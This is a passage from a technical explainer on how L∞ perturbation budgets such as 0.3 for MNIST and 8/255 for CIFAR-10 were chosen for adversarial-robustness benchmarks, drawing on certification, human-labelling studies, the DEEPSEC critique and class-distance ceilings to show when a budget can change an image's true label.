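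These intervals are often wider than necessary, so the calculation fails to certify some images on which the network is robust. Zhang and colleagues made training more stable by adding a tighter bound, computed backwards from the network's output. At a budget of 0.4, the share of test digits without a proof fell to 12.06%, from the best earlier result of 15.01%. The network misread 2.17% of unaltered digits. PGD raised the error to 9.47%, so the worst-case error, measured against the original labels, lies between 9.47% and 12.06%.

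This was an impressive result at a budget where ordinary adversarial training had failed completely, but 0.4 is above the rough ceiling implied by Goodfellow's table. The best result at the standard budget of 0.3, which left 7.02% of digits unproven, also came from a network that Zhang and colleagues had trained at 0.4. Training at the larger budget helped the network score well at the smaller one, but it also trained the network to give the same answer on some images that people read as a different digit.

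Tramèr and colleagues, who give the classifier's proven accuracy as 87%, tested it on their own altered digits. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatic images at 0.4, as the proof would suggest. It agreed with people on 63% of these images (60% in the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the hand-made ones, not much better than guessing among ten digits. People gave a new label to 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a classifier that always kept the original label could agree with them on at most 63% and 12%, the same scores the certified classifier got.

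The proof establishes that f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of at most 0.4 per pixel, where y is the label of the original digit. The classifier is right about all those images only if O(x + δ) = y as well, which the interval calculation does not check. Zhang and colleagues call their figure a guaranteed upper bound on test error under any allowed perturbation. The figure is a valid bound on how often the classifier's answer differs from the original label, but it bounds how often the classifier misreads an altered digit only if no change within the budget alters the correct label.

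*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) names these two requirements. Robustness is "constant-in-the-ball" if the classifier labels the original correctly and gives the same answer throughout the ball, and "exact-in-the-ball" if the answer matches the true label at every point. Researchers have studied exactness much less, probably because it is harder to prove. Proving constancy takes only the network, one image and its label, while proving exactness takes a rule that gives the true label of every image in the ball. For handwritten digits, such a rule would itself be the perfect classifier of the lemma.

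Extending the proof from 87% of the test digits to all of them would not have helped, because the classifier would then have been certain to disagree with people on every perturbed image they labeled differently from the original.

### How such a classifier can do well on test digits

A classifier can ignore changes that people notice and still read 98% of ordinary digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly robust features", their term for image properties that predict the label throughout a dataset and are hard for an attacker to change, but do not determine the label in general.

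A made-up dataset with two classes shows the mechanism. Each image in it has two measurements. The first defines the class, and is 0.3 for class A and 0.7 for class B. The second is 0 for class A and 1 for class B in every image collected so far, but this is an accident of how someone collected them. Now allow an attacker to change each measurement by up to 0.4, and compare two classifiers:

- One compares the first measurement with 0.5. It is always right, even under attack. But the attacker can move 0.3 to 0.7, and the classifier then correctly changes its answer. The standard test counts this as an error, so its robust accuracy is 0%.
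- The other compares the second measurement with 0.5. The attacker can raise 0 to 0.4 or lower 1 to 0.6, and neither change crosses the threshold. Its robust accuracy is 100%, and one can prove it. But whenever the attacker changes the first measurement enough to change the class, this classifier is wrong.

Both classifiers have perfect accuracy on unaltered images. The one that uses the accidental measurement also gets a perfect robustness score, and robust training would produce that classifier. A larger sample of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the two measurements always agree in such samples.

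Real digits don't divide so cleanly, but rounding each pixel has a similar effect on them, because it undoes the attack even when a person now reads a different digit. The 2019 paper suggests that some defences with very high reported robustness on MNIST probably fit peculiarities of the dataset in this way, without agreeing with people more often.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, is a natural remedy. If a feature predicts the label only because MNIST digits are so uniform, more varied digits should make it less reliable and push the classifier towards features that people also use. Tramèr and colleagues found that augmentation removed some of the excessive invariance. Its effect depends, however, on which alterations the copies contain.

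The 2019 evidence that robust training causes the problem is mixed. When people gave an L∞ image a new label, every classifier in that study, including an undefended one, still gave the old label, except for one correct answer by a network trained for L2 robustness. The images with a few heavily changed pixels were more informative. The undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the successful ones, while a defence designed for that kind of change agreed on 38%. However, another robust classifier reached 58%, and all these percentages come from only about 55 images. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that defences reduce accuracy on invariance-based examples. For the certified network, robust training is almost certainly the cause, because it rewarded the original label across the whole 0.4 ball.

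In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) tested the causal claim on a problem that needs no human judges. They trained networks to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all its points. Attaching a second graph by a single link cannot change which of the original links belong to the tree. If the second graph is attached by two links, an original link may drop out, and an exact algorithm can determine which one.

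Dong and Qin then trained networks to ignore the attachments that make no difference. Such attachments wrongly changed the network's answer in 2.91% of cases after ordinary training, and in 0.52% to 2.02% after the new training, depending on the method. But the newly trained networks also ignored more of the attachments that did matter. They responded to these in 66.0% to 79.0% of cases, down from 97.6%. Accuracy on unaltered graphs of the training size stayed essentially the same.

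Their response to another kind of edit, which gave a new weight to a link inside the original graph, also stayed near 99.5%. A researcher who had checked only that kind would have reported better invariance with no loss. Detecting the loss requires label-changing edits that resemble the edits used in training, which Tramèr and colleagues achieved by staying inside the L∞ ball.

Data augmentation can make a network less responsive to changes that matter. When Dong and Qin added graphs with harmless attachments to the training data, the response to attachments that mattered fell to 76.9%, even with no extra penalty for changing an answer. A network can learn to disregard a kind of alteration altogether if it never changes the label during training.

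The loss was also avoidable. Dong and Qin ran the ordinarily trained network separately on each part of the graph that a single link or point joins to the rest. This removed all the wrong changes and left the response to attachments that mattered at 98.1%. They could do this because they knew how the problem divides into independent parts, but nobody knows a comparable division for images.

### How far the result extends

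The 2019 paper accepted that MNIST is unusual, but argued that its peculiarities should make it the easiest image dataset for a norm-based defence, so a failure there is all the more serious. This is a good argument against treating L∞ distance as a substitute for meaning, but it is weaker evidence about particular budgets on other datasets, since 0.4 is almost thirteen times 8/255.

Critics can also point out that the worst figures come from images made by hand, but the certificate covers every image within the budget, so one such image is enough to show that the budget can change a label. The objection would matter if the classifier's developers had instead promised good average performance against automatic attacks. The 88% measures how often careful editing succeeds, not the share of the ball in which the label has changed. An attacker may have good reason to do such editing. Someone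 who alters a number on a form so that a clerk and a machine read it differently gains from the disagreement, whichever of them still reads the original number.

Most large changes to a digit leave it readable. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered images by at least a set L2 distance while keeping the network's prediction the same. On MNIST the changes reached an L2 length of about 11, roughly equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.4. A second network, used as a rough substitute for human readers, still classified 94% of the digits correctly. Borji's method moves an image in whatever direction makes the network more confident of the original label, whereas Tramèr and colleagues moved theirs towards another digit. Whether a digit stays readable after a change of this size therefore depends heavily on where the change falls.

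Borji's results were worse for photographs. In a pilot study, five people recognized only about 8% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, although the network's answers had not changed. They usually said they could not tell what the image showed, so few of these images are invariance-based examples, which by definition require a new label. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks kept its original answers just as reliably on images altered this much.

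The word "fundamental" in the title of the 2020 paper is also disputed. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied networks that classify the points of a graph from their features and links. They generated the graphs from a known random process, so they could calculate the most likely class of any point after an attacker had added or removed links, and they used this calculation as the oracle. Every network they tested kept its answer beyond the point where the most likely class had changed. They found that this unwanted behavior made up a considerable part of what researchers usually report as robustness.

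Gosch and colleagues then redefined robustness so that only changes that preserve the class count as attacks. Under that definition, they proved that a classifier can be both as accurate and as robust as possible when it labels a newly added point. Accuracy and robustness therefore do not inherently conflict. The conflict that Tramèr and colleagues describe comes from requiring a constant answer across a ball of fixed size, and it is unavoidable for anyone who tests with such a ball and a budget above ε*(x).

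The better definition is difficult to apply to images without an oracle. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to do so in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, using CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual budget. They found that ordinary adversarial training at this budget lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%, and attributed part of the loss to contradictory labels. In one example, an attack makes a frog look partly like a deer, but training still uses the label "frog".

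Their method trains the network to make the same prediction for an altered image as for the original when a measure of perceptual similarity rates the change as small. For images from stronger attacks, which may look like another class, the network learns a blend of its predictions for the original and for an even more heavily altered version. The network's own predictions are used in place of human labels for these altered images, which is risky because the network may itself be too invariant. Addepalli and colleagues did not try to extend the method to 32/255, because they considered robustness at that budget practically irrelevant when so many labels change.

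The 2019 paper had drawn a more modest lesson, that researchers should set the radius of the ball with care. It also said that one radius for a whole dataset may be hard to find, because some pairs of digits are much easier to convert into each other than other pairs. For example, its automatic method always used a 7 or a 4 as the target when altering a 1, because those produced the most convincing results. A budget small enough for the most easily altered digit would preserve every label in the dataset, but it would test most of the other digits far less severely than their own ε*(x) allows.

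## CIFAR-10 at 8/255: where the number came from and what people see

The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 became standard through the same 2017 paper as MNIST's 0.3, and Mądry and colleagues gave no reason for either number. For MNIST, they could have cited the footnote about the gap between ink and paper pixel values. Colour photographs have no such gap, so the case for 8/255 has to rest on what people see in the altered pictures.

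### From 0.1 to eight grey levels

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 0.1. Their single-step attack made a convolutional maxout network misclassify 87.15% of the test images, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. They measured ε on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the pixel range, which would be about 25 grey levels. Unprocessed CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the pixel range, so if the preprocessing had only rescaled them, 0.1 would correspond to about 13 grey levels. If it also mixed neighbouring pixels, no single conversion exists. The footnote on 0.1 describes the preprocessing but gives no reason for choosing that value.

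Mądry and colleagues went back to the original pixel scale and set ε = 8. During training, their attack starts from a random point in the ball and takes seven steps, each moving a pixel value by two grey levels. Four steps can take a pixel from its original value to the edge of the ball. These settings would suit a budget of 6 or 10 about as well as 8. The paper's general remark that the allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity doesn't single out 8 either.

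The network was a widened ResNet, a common type of image classifier. With ordinary training, it labeled 95.2% of the unaltered test images correctly. With adversarial training, it labeled 87.3% of them correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack altered the images. Mądry and colleagues knew of no earlier network that had done so well against such a broad set of attacks, but they called the result "still far from satisfactory".

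Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) also opened a public contest, *cifar10 challenge*, for attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. They again gave no reason for this limit. As with MNIST, they kept the network's parameters secret at first, then released them in December 2017. Their first attack on the released network left its accuracy at 47.04%, and by August 2018 the best submission had reduced this to 44.71%. They hoped that later work on defences would adopt the same format, so that results would be easier to reproduce and compare. That is a good reason to keep a budget once it has been chosen, but not a reason to choose 8 over 4 or 12.

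Neither the paper nor the challenge contains a reason for choosing 8. The value may have been chosen for convenience, since 8 is a power of two, like the budgets of 2, 4 and 16 grey levels in other papers, but this is a guess.

### A rival at half the size

The same research group did not treat 8/255 as settled. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used 4/255 as their default for CIFAR-10, and they didn't explain that number either. They described the choice of allowed changes as a question that depends on the domain. In one experiment they compared three budgets, using each for both training and attack:

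| Budget | Adversarially trained network, unaltered images | Same network under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The ordinary network scored 92.20% on unaltered images, but an attacker who could change each pixel by at most two grey levels fooled it on almost all of them. A budget of 8/255 is therefore not needed to show that ordinary networks are fragile. The larger budget makes the task harder for defences, and their accuracy on unaltered images is seven points lower than at 4/255.

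Tsipras and colleagues explain this tradeoff with an artificial problem in which the label y is either +1 or −1. One feature of each example equals y 95% of the time. Each of the d other features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so a single one barely helps predict y. But with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of these features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y more than 99% of the time.

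An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 shifts each weak feature against the label, so their average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on them is wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is 1 or −1, which a shift of 0.06 can't reverse, so a classifier that uses only it scores 95% with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can match both the first one's ordinary accuracy and the second one's robustness. In this example, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

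The conflict depends on ε. An attacker limited to 0.01 could only reduce the average of the weak features from 0.03 to 0.02, so they would remain useful. The budget therefore acts roughly as a threshold for which features a robust classifier can use. If photographs work in a similar way, choosing between 4/255 and 8/255 partly determines what a network can learn from.

It can also decide which training method looks better. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, proposed leaving the most important parts of each picture unperturbed during adversarial training. They trained large CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at four budgets:

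| Test budget | Standard adversarial training | Important regions left alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 86.1% |
| 1/255 | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| 2/255 | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| 4/255 | 66.3% | 63.0% |
| 8/255 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Redgrave and Czajka's method is slightly ahead at one grey level and nine points behind at eight. They argue that the smaller budgets matter more, because people can spot the larger changes. In their survey of 330 people, participants recognised pictures attacked at 8/255 as altered more than 80% of the time. However, the survey used photographs of birds at 224 by 224 pixels, and participants had first seen an example of an attack at 8/255, so we can't assume the figure holds for CIFAR-10's thumbnails. The result still makes it risky to defend 8/255 as invisible in general. Someone can defend the budget as label-preserving even if the noise is visible, provided that people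 still see the same object.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined that condition while trying to explain why robustness on CIFAR-10 remained unsolved. The best networks labeled nearly all unaltered images correctly, but the best robust accuracy at 8/255 was about 71%, and the team wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would close the gap.

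They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on as many as 100 million synthetic pictures from image generators. They then fitted a formula for the loss L, which here covers both unaltered and attacked images. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that remains with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The best fit had A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

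To express this as accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of networks they had already trained:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

Setting L to 0.48 gives 89.8%, hence their predicted ceiling of about 90%. They estimated that reaching it would take 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time about 3,000 years.

The line fits well in the range they observed, but their best network reached only 73.71%, so the ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the data. The ceiling also depends on the formula. An alternative version, in which low-quality data can limit the benefit of a larger dataset, gave E = 0.52, which corresponds to 86.8% on the same line. These differences don't undermine the prediction that progress will level off below 100%, but they make the exact figure of 90% less reliable.

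According to the formulas, earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used this guidance to train their best network, which had 366 million parameters and processed 500 million training samples. It labeled 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, and AutoAttack reduced this to 73.71%.

A loss that never disappears might come from a badly chosen formula, or from the test itself if some attacked pictures no longer show the object in the label. No classifier could get those pictures right except by luck.

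### What people saw in the images that fooled the network

Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of their team labeled the attacked versions, choosing among the ten classes and marking each answer as high or low confidence. They worked in batches of 100 over several days, at home or in their offices, and then labeled the original images. An early version of GPT-4 that could read images also labeled the attacked versions.

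The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This rule accounts for lucky guesses, which were common among low-confidence answers. By this standard, 1,902 images were valid and 727, about 7% of the whole test set, were invalid.

In 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 280, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues called these images deceptive because they show a convincing object of the wrong class. In the paper's examples, the attack gives a cat bird features and a horse dog features. The rest of the invalid images were ambiguous, with no object that people could identify clearly.

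The researchers then estimated accuracy on the full test set, first with all 10,000 images and then without the 727 invalid ones:

| | All images | Invalid images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person | 90.46% | 96.46% |

GPT-4 named the original class in 44.12% of the 2,629 images, which corresponds to 85.31% accuracy on the full set. Human accuracy is very close to the ceiling that the scaling formula predicted, and Bartoldson and colleagues took this as support for both estimates. They concluded that the benchmark cannot be solved in its current form, and that researchers should screen out invalid images or design attacks that avoid producing them.

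The deceptive images are the most important finding for the budget. If people see a dog in an altered picture of a horse, the network's answer of "dog" is correct, but the benchmark counts it as an error. In the invariance-based examples of Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, people's answer changes and the network's does not. Both kinds of image show that a budget is too large for some pictures. For roughly 3% of CIFAR-10 test images, some change allowed at 8/255 appears to alter the correct label.

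The true share could be higher. AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, not people, so it would have produced a picture of another class only when that picture also fooled the network. An attack designed to change what people see might succeed on many more images. For the same reason, Bartoldson and colleagues note that their 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would perform against an attack designed to fool them.

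The estimate for people also assumes that they would have labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, although nobody showed them those images. For every 1% of those images that they would have misread, the 90.46% falls by about 0.7 points. A few such errors are likely, because the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Some of the 7,371 might also have been invalid, because people would no longer have given them the original label even though the network did. The researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so removing them could only raise its score.

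About a third of the errors that people made on the attacked images would probably have occurred without the attack. The reported figures imply that the three labellers were right about 64% of the time on the 2,629 attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues describe this as 25% lower than on the originals, which puts accuracy on the originals at about 89% if they mean percentage points, or 85% if they mean a proportion. Either way, people disagreed with the dataset's label on more than a tenth of these images before any attack.

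This isn't surprising, given how the images were selected. The network got 632 of the unaltered test images (6.32%) wrong, and these make up about a quarter of the 2,629. Many of them are probably hard to recognise. An altered image could count as invalid even if people had also misread the original, for instance because it was a poor photograph. The attack itself increased human error by closer to six points than the nearly ten in the headline figure.

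The study also had only three human labellers, all from the team running it. Their knowledge of the dataset should have helped them, but they may also have expected attacked images to be misleading. A larger group of outsiders could give quite different numbers, especially for the ambiguous images, where the classification depends on how confident people feel. GPT-4 served as a fourth labeller but is a doubtful substitute for a person, since its accuracy rose by about five points in a trial where the prompt included a warning that some images had been attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged that the study was small and put some of the images into a public online quiz to collect more answers.

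These problems affect the percentages more than the basic finding that 8/255 can change what a picture appears to show. A few clear cases are enough to establish that, and readers can check the printed examples themselves. Removing the invalid images also gives a more realistic idea of what a perfect score would be, but it doesn't support the claim that networks are closer to human performance than the benchmark suggests. It raises the scores of the network and the average person by about six points each, so the gap between them remains 17 points.

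### Attacks on robust networks change more of the picture

How often an attack changes the label a person would give an image depends partly on the network it targets. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker facing an ordinary classifier shifts thousands of weak features slightly, and a person who judges by the strong feature would notice nothing. A robust classifier ignores the weak features, so the attacker has to change the strong one, which the person would notice.

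Addepalli and colleagues drew this conclusion from the same problem in 2022 and used it in their method. They made training pictures that resembled another class by attacking the robust network they were training. They also observed that gradient attacks on ordinary networks tend not to change a picture's apparent class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite similar evidence from an earlier experiment on ImageNet photographs, in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily.

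The 2017 results fit this account, although Mądry and colleagues reported them for another purpose. They attacked an ordinarily trained copy of their network at 8/255 and ran the altered images through the robust one. It labeled 86.0% of them correctly, barely below its 87.3% on unaltered images. When they attacked a second robust network, the first one's accuracy on the resulting images fell to 64.2%. The attacks on the two kinds of network evidently relied on different features, even though the budget was the same.

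The count of 727 invalid images is therefore specific to one attack on one network. A less robust network would probably produce fewer, because an attack could fool it with changes that mean nothing to people, and a more robust one might produce more. It is hard to repair the benchmark by deleting a fixed list of images, because the same photograph could yield a valid adversarial image for one network and an invalid one for another.

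It also means that a budget can seem safe for years and then cause problems as defences improve. The ball around each photograph has always contained some images that look like another class, but while networks were fragile, attacks could usually succeed without finding them. This may be why Addepalli and colleagues could describe changes of 8/255 as imperceptible, and therefore certain to preserve the label, two years before Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of apparent exceptions. Most of the networks that Addepalli and colleagues trained had robust accuracy of about 50%, and they judged the images by eye, without an experiment.

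The problem also affects training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse altered by the weaker, ten-step attack they used in training, and it could pass for a horse or a dog. Training on such a picture with the label "horse" teaches the network to ignore evidence that people would use. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the largest training runs used hundreds of millions of altered pictures.

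### Where 8/255 sits among larger budgets

Addepalli and colleagues divide the images in a ball into two sets, using O(x) for the label that a person would give to x:

$$OI(x) = \{\hat{x} : O(\hat{x}) = O(x)\} \qquad OS(x) = \{\hat{x} : O(\hat{x}) \neq O(x)\}$$

Both sets include only images within the budget. The first, called oracle-invariant, contains images that keep their original label after the change, and the second, called oracle-sensitive, contains images whose label changes. A network should keep its answer on the first set and give the same answer as people on the second. It has no required answer for images that nobody can identify.

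On CIFAR-10, they consider the second set empty at 8/255. At 16/255 it contains some images, and at 32/255 attacks often change the label. Results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the second set already contains some images at 8/255. The division remains useful because it depends only on the images and the budget, while invariance-based and sensitivity-based examples also depend on a particular classifier.

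The division changes how one measures robustness at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues argue that AutoAttack is unsuitable at this budget because its gradient-based attacks can change a picture's apparent class. They prefer two attacks that use no gradients, search for changes by querying the network thousands of times and, they say, usually leave the object recognisable. Their largest CIFAR-10 network kept 35.31% accuracy against this pair and 26.57% against AutoAttack.

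Changed labels may not account for the whole difference of nearly nine points. Attacks without gradients are generally weaker, so they may also have missed some changes that would have fooled the network without changing the correct label. Separating the two explanations would require people to look at the images.

Addepalli and colleagues also suggest that pictures with more contrast tolerate more change. In their examples, objects that stand out strongly from the background remain recognisable at the largest budgets, while a similar change can turn a low-contrast picture into something else. Similarly, the strong contrast between ink and paper in MNIST leaves room for a large ε. Contrast would also explain some differences between datasets. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they put the limit of invisible change at 4/255, half their figure for CIFAR-10.

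Mądry's group had reached a similar view of very large budgets by 2018. Tsipras and colleagues allowed changes of 0.125, or about 32 grey levels, to show what a robust CIFAR-10 network responds to. They wrote that changes this large could actually alter an image's class, and that training against them would be impossible. Their list of such large budgets also includes 0.3 for MNIST, even though they trained their own MNIST networks with that value.

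Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) also tested such limits with people. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* reports three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, with 399 participants in all. They distinguished two ways a distance limit can fail. It can exclude pictures that look the same as the original, such as a slightly rotated photograph, or include pictures that look different. Other researchers had already demonstrated the first failure, so the studies tested for the second.

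Sharif and colleagues divided participants into three groups and asked each person to label 25 images. They asked for labels because pictures can be similar in many ways, so asking people whether two pictures are similar gives unclear answers. One group saw the originals, another saw images altered to fool a network, and the third saw images that the researchers had altered, within the same limit, to mislead people as well. If two groups disagree about what a picture shows, its two versions must look different. The networks were the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues.

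The images designed to mislead people often did. In the L0 study, changing about 4% of the pixels in a digit reduced people's accuracy to 3%. The L∞ study allowed changes of about 25/255, three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so it doesn't show what happens at 8/255. Sharif and colleagues also cautioned that adversarial examples in earlier papers might still be imperceptible, because an attack need not produce every image its limit allows. Yet the deceptive images of Bartoldson and colleagues stayed within 8/255 and came from a standard benchmark attack that was not designed to mislead people.

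## The DEEPSEC dispute: when a budget is too large

In 2019 Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 of the pixel range (about 25 and 51 grey levels), which are about three and six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Some of their tables went up to 0.5 and 0.6. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objected that these budgets were too large to be meaningful, because an L∞ limit exists to ensure that the true label cannot change.

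The size of the budget was one of many complaints about DEEPSEC. DEEPSEC made its adversarial images by attacking undefended networks and then tested defended networks on the same images, so its attacks took no account of the defences. Carlini also found errors in the attacks. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported that the fast gradient sign method fooled a network 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's version of the attack fooled the same network 66% of the time.

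Carlini added that most of the defences came with a stated threat model, which DEEPSEC ignored. Mądry and colleagues, for example, claimed robustness on CIFAR-10 only up to 8/255. Carlini accepted that researchers may test a defence outside its stated limits if they say so.

### The reply, and two different scales

The DEEPSEC team answered on the project's public issue tracker that Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1 on CIFAR-10 in 2014, and that it had included the larger values only for comparison.

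The two values of 0.1 differ in size. Goodfellow and colleagues applied theirs to preprocessed images, where it corresponds to about 13 grey levels if the preprocessing only rescaled the pixels. Carlini's unfinished draft of the critique mentions that DEEPSEC's code kept pixel values between 0 and 1 in at least one attack. On that scale 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels, roughly double the earlier budget. The precedent doesn't cover 0.2, and it is a weak justification for 0.1 because Goodfellow and colleagues gave no reason for their choice and were showing that ordinary networks fail, whereas DEEPSEC was comparing defences.

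Carlini also claimed in the draft, but not in the finished version, that people often struggle to classify CIFAR-10 images with noise of size 0.1. Carlini cited no experiment for this, but the L∞ study by Sharif and colleagues used almost the same limit, about 25/255, and images altered to mislead people often misled them.

The second half of the reply is more reasonable, because results at very large budgets can show whether an attack works properly, even when they are no use for judging the defence. Carlini points out in his draft that an attack with no limit should always succeed, if only by turning the image into a real example of another class. Accuracy should therefore keep falling as the budget grows, and if it stops falling well above chance, the attack is flawed.

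DEEPSEC's results failed a check of this kind. In its MNIST results, an attacker succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. A capable attacker can't do worse with a larger budget, because every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6. In his draft, Carlini attributes the result to DEEPSEC's use of a single-step attack for this comparison, which can't make a smaller change even when one would work better.

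### Solid grey at 0.5

Showing that a budget is too large doesn't always require a judgement about what people see. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every test image into the same grey square, so robust accuracy can't exceed the share of test images in the most common class. That share is 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, and 11.35% on MNIST. Guessing at random can't raise this limit, because the probabilities of the answers must add up to 100%.

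Mądry and colleagues had used this argument in 2017 against an earlier paper on adversarial training by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Shaham and colleagues had tested their network only with the fast gradient sign method, which Mądry and colleagues considered unreliable on its own. If the budget refers to pixel values from 0 to 1, the 70% reflects the attack's failure to find adversarial examples rather than the network's robustness.

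Above 0.5, the attacker can do more than erase the picture. From any starting value, a pixel can reach every value between 1 − ε and ε. At 0.6, this is the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so the attacker can choose any target image t and produce

$$x^*_i = 0.4 + 0.2\,t_i$$

regardless of the original. This is the target at a fifth of its normal contrast, spread over 51 grey levels. As Carlini noted, DEEPSEC's largest budget therefore allows any image to become a faint version of any other. A classifier that still gave the original label would be ignoring the only picture in front of it.

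A budget of 0.5 is the smallest that can turn every image solid grey, including those with pure black and pure white pixels. Many images need a much smaller budget. For example, 0.2 is enough to erase an image whose pixel values all lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Half the distance between two classes

An attacker can defeat every classifier without turning images into a grey square. If two images with different labels are an L∞ distance D apart, the image halfway between them is within reach of both once ε is at least D/2. Any classifier must then fail the robustness test on at least one of them. Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9 gave a rough ceiling of this kind on ε for MNIST.

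Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances on four datasets by finding, for every training image, the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset and compares half of it with the usual budget. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class subset of ImageNet.

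| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Usual budget | Budget as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 (94 grey levels) | 0.3 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27 grey levels) | 8/255 | 30% |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 (12 grey levels) | 8/255 | 67% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 (23 grey levels) | 4/255 | 17% |

The usual budgets are all below the ceiling, and far below it on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The margin is much smaller on MNIST. The distance between classes has to be more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues took 0.1 as the typical MNIST budget, and the distance is more than seven times that, but it is only about two and a half times the more common budget of 0.3.

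The ImageNet figure also needs to be read with caution because Yang and colleagues used images of only 64 by 64 pixels and nine classes rather than 1,000. Splitting a class such as "dog" into breeds creates new pairs of images with different labels, so the smallest distance can only stay the same or fall.

Yang and colleagues also proved a converse. If every pair of images from different classes is at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to r. This classifier assigns each image to the class that has the nearest member. An original image from class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. Moving it by at most r leaves it within r of class y and at least r from every other class, so class y is still the nearest, apart from possible ties when the image moves by exactly r.

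### One bad pair costs little

Yang and colleagues left out a handful of images when calculating the smallest distances in the table. SVHN contains one picture twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and Restricted ImageNet contains three pictures twice, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. The distance between two copies is zero, and so is the ceiling for that pair, because no classifier can label both copies correctly even without an attacker. Yang and colleagues also excluded a few very noisy or mislabelled images.

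The smallest distance between images from different classes determines only the budget at which a perfect score becomes impossible. To find out how much accuracy is lost, we have to count conflicts between images. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) did this for two-class problems in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. They call two images from different classes "adversarially indistinguishable" if the attacker can turn both into the same image.

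Suppose a test set contains five cats and five dogs. If each cat conflicts with a different dog, each of the five pairs forces an error, so no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy. If instead one cat conflicts with all five dogs, there are still five conflicts, but a classifier can misclassify that cat and get the other nine images right. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that when classifiers may take any form, the best possible one makes exactly as many errors as the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no images.

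They proposed using the result to judge whether a budget is large or small, and compared the minimum error with the error of existing robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The gap between the two widened as the budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. According to Yang and colleagues, such calculations give a minimum error of zero at typical budgets, which agrees with the distances they measured. Later work has extended the method to more classes, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) adapts it to measures of error commonly used to train networks, such as cross-entropy.

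### Why a budget below the ceiling can still change labels

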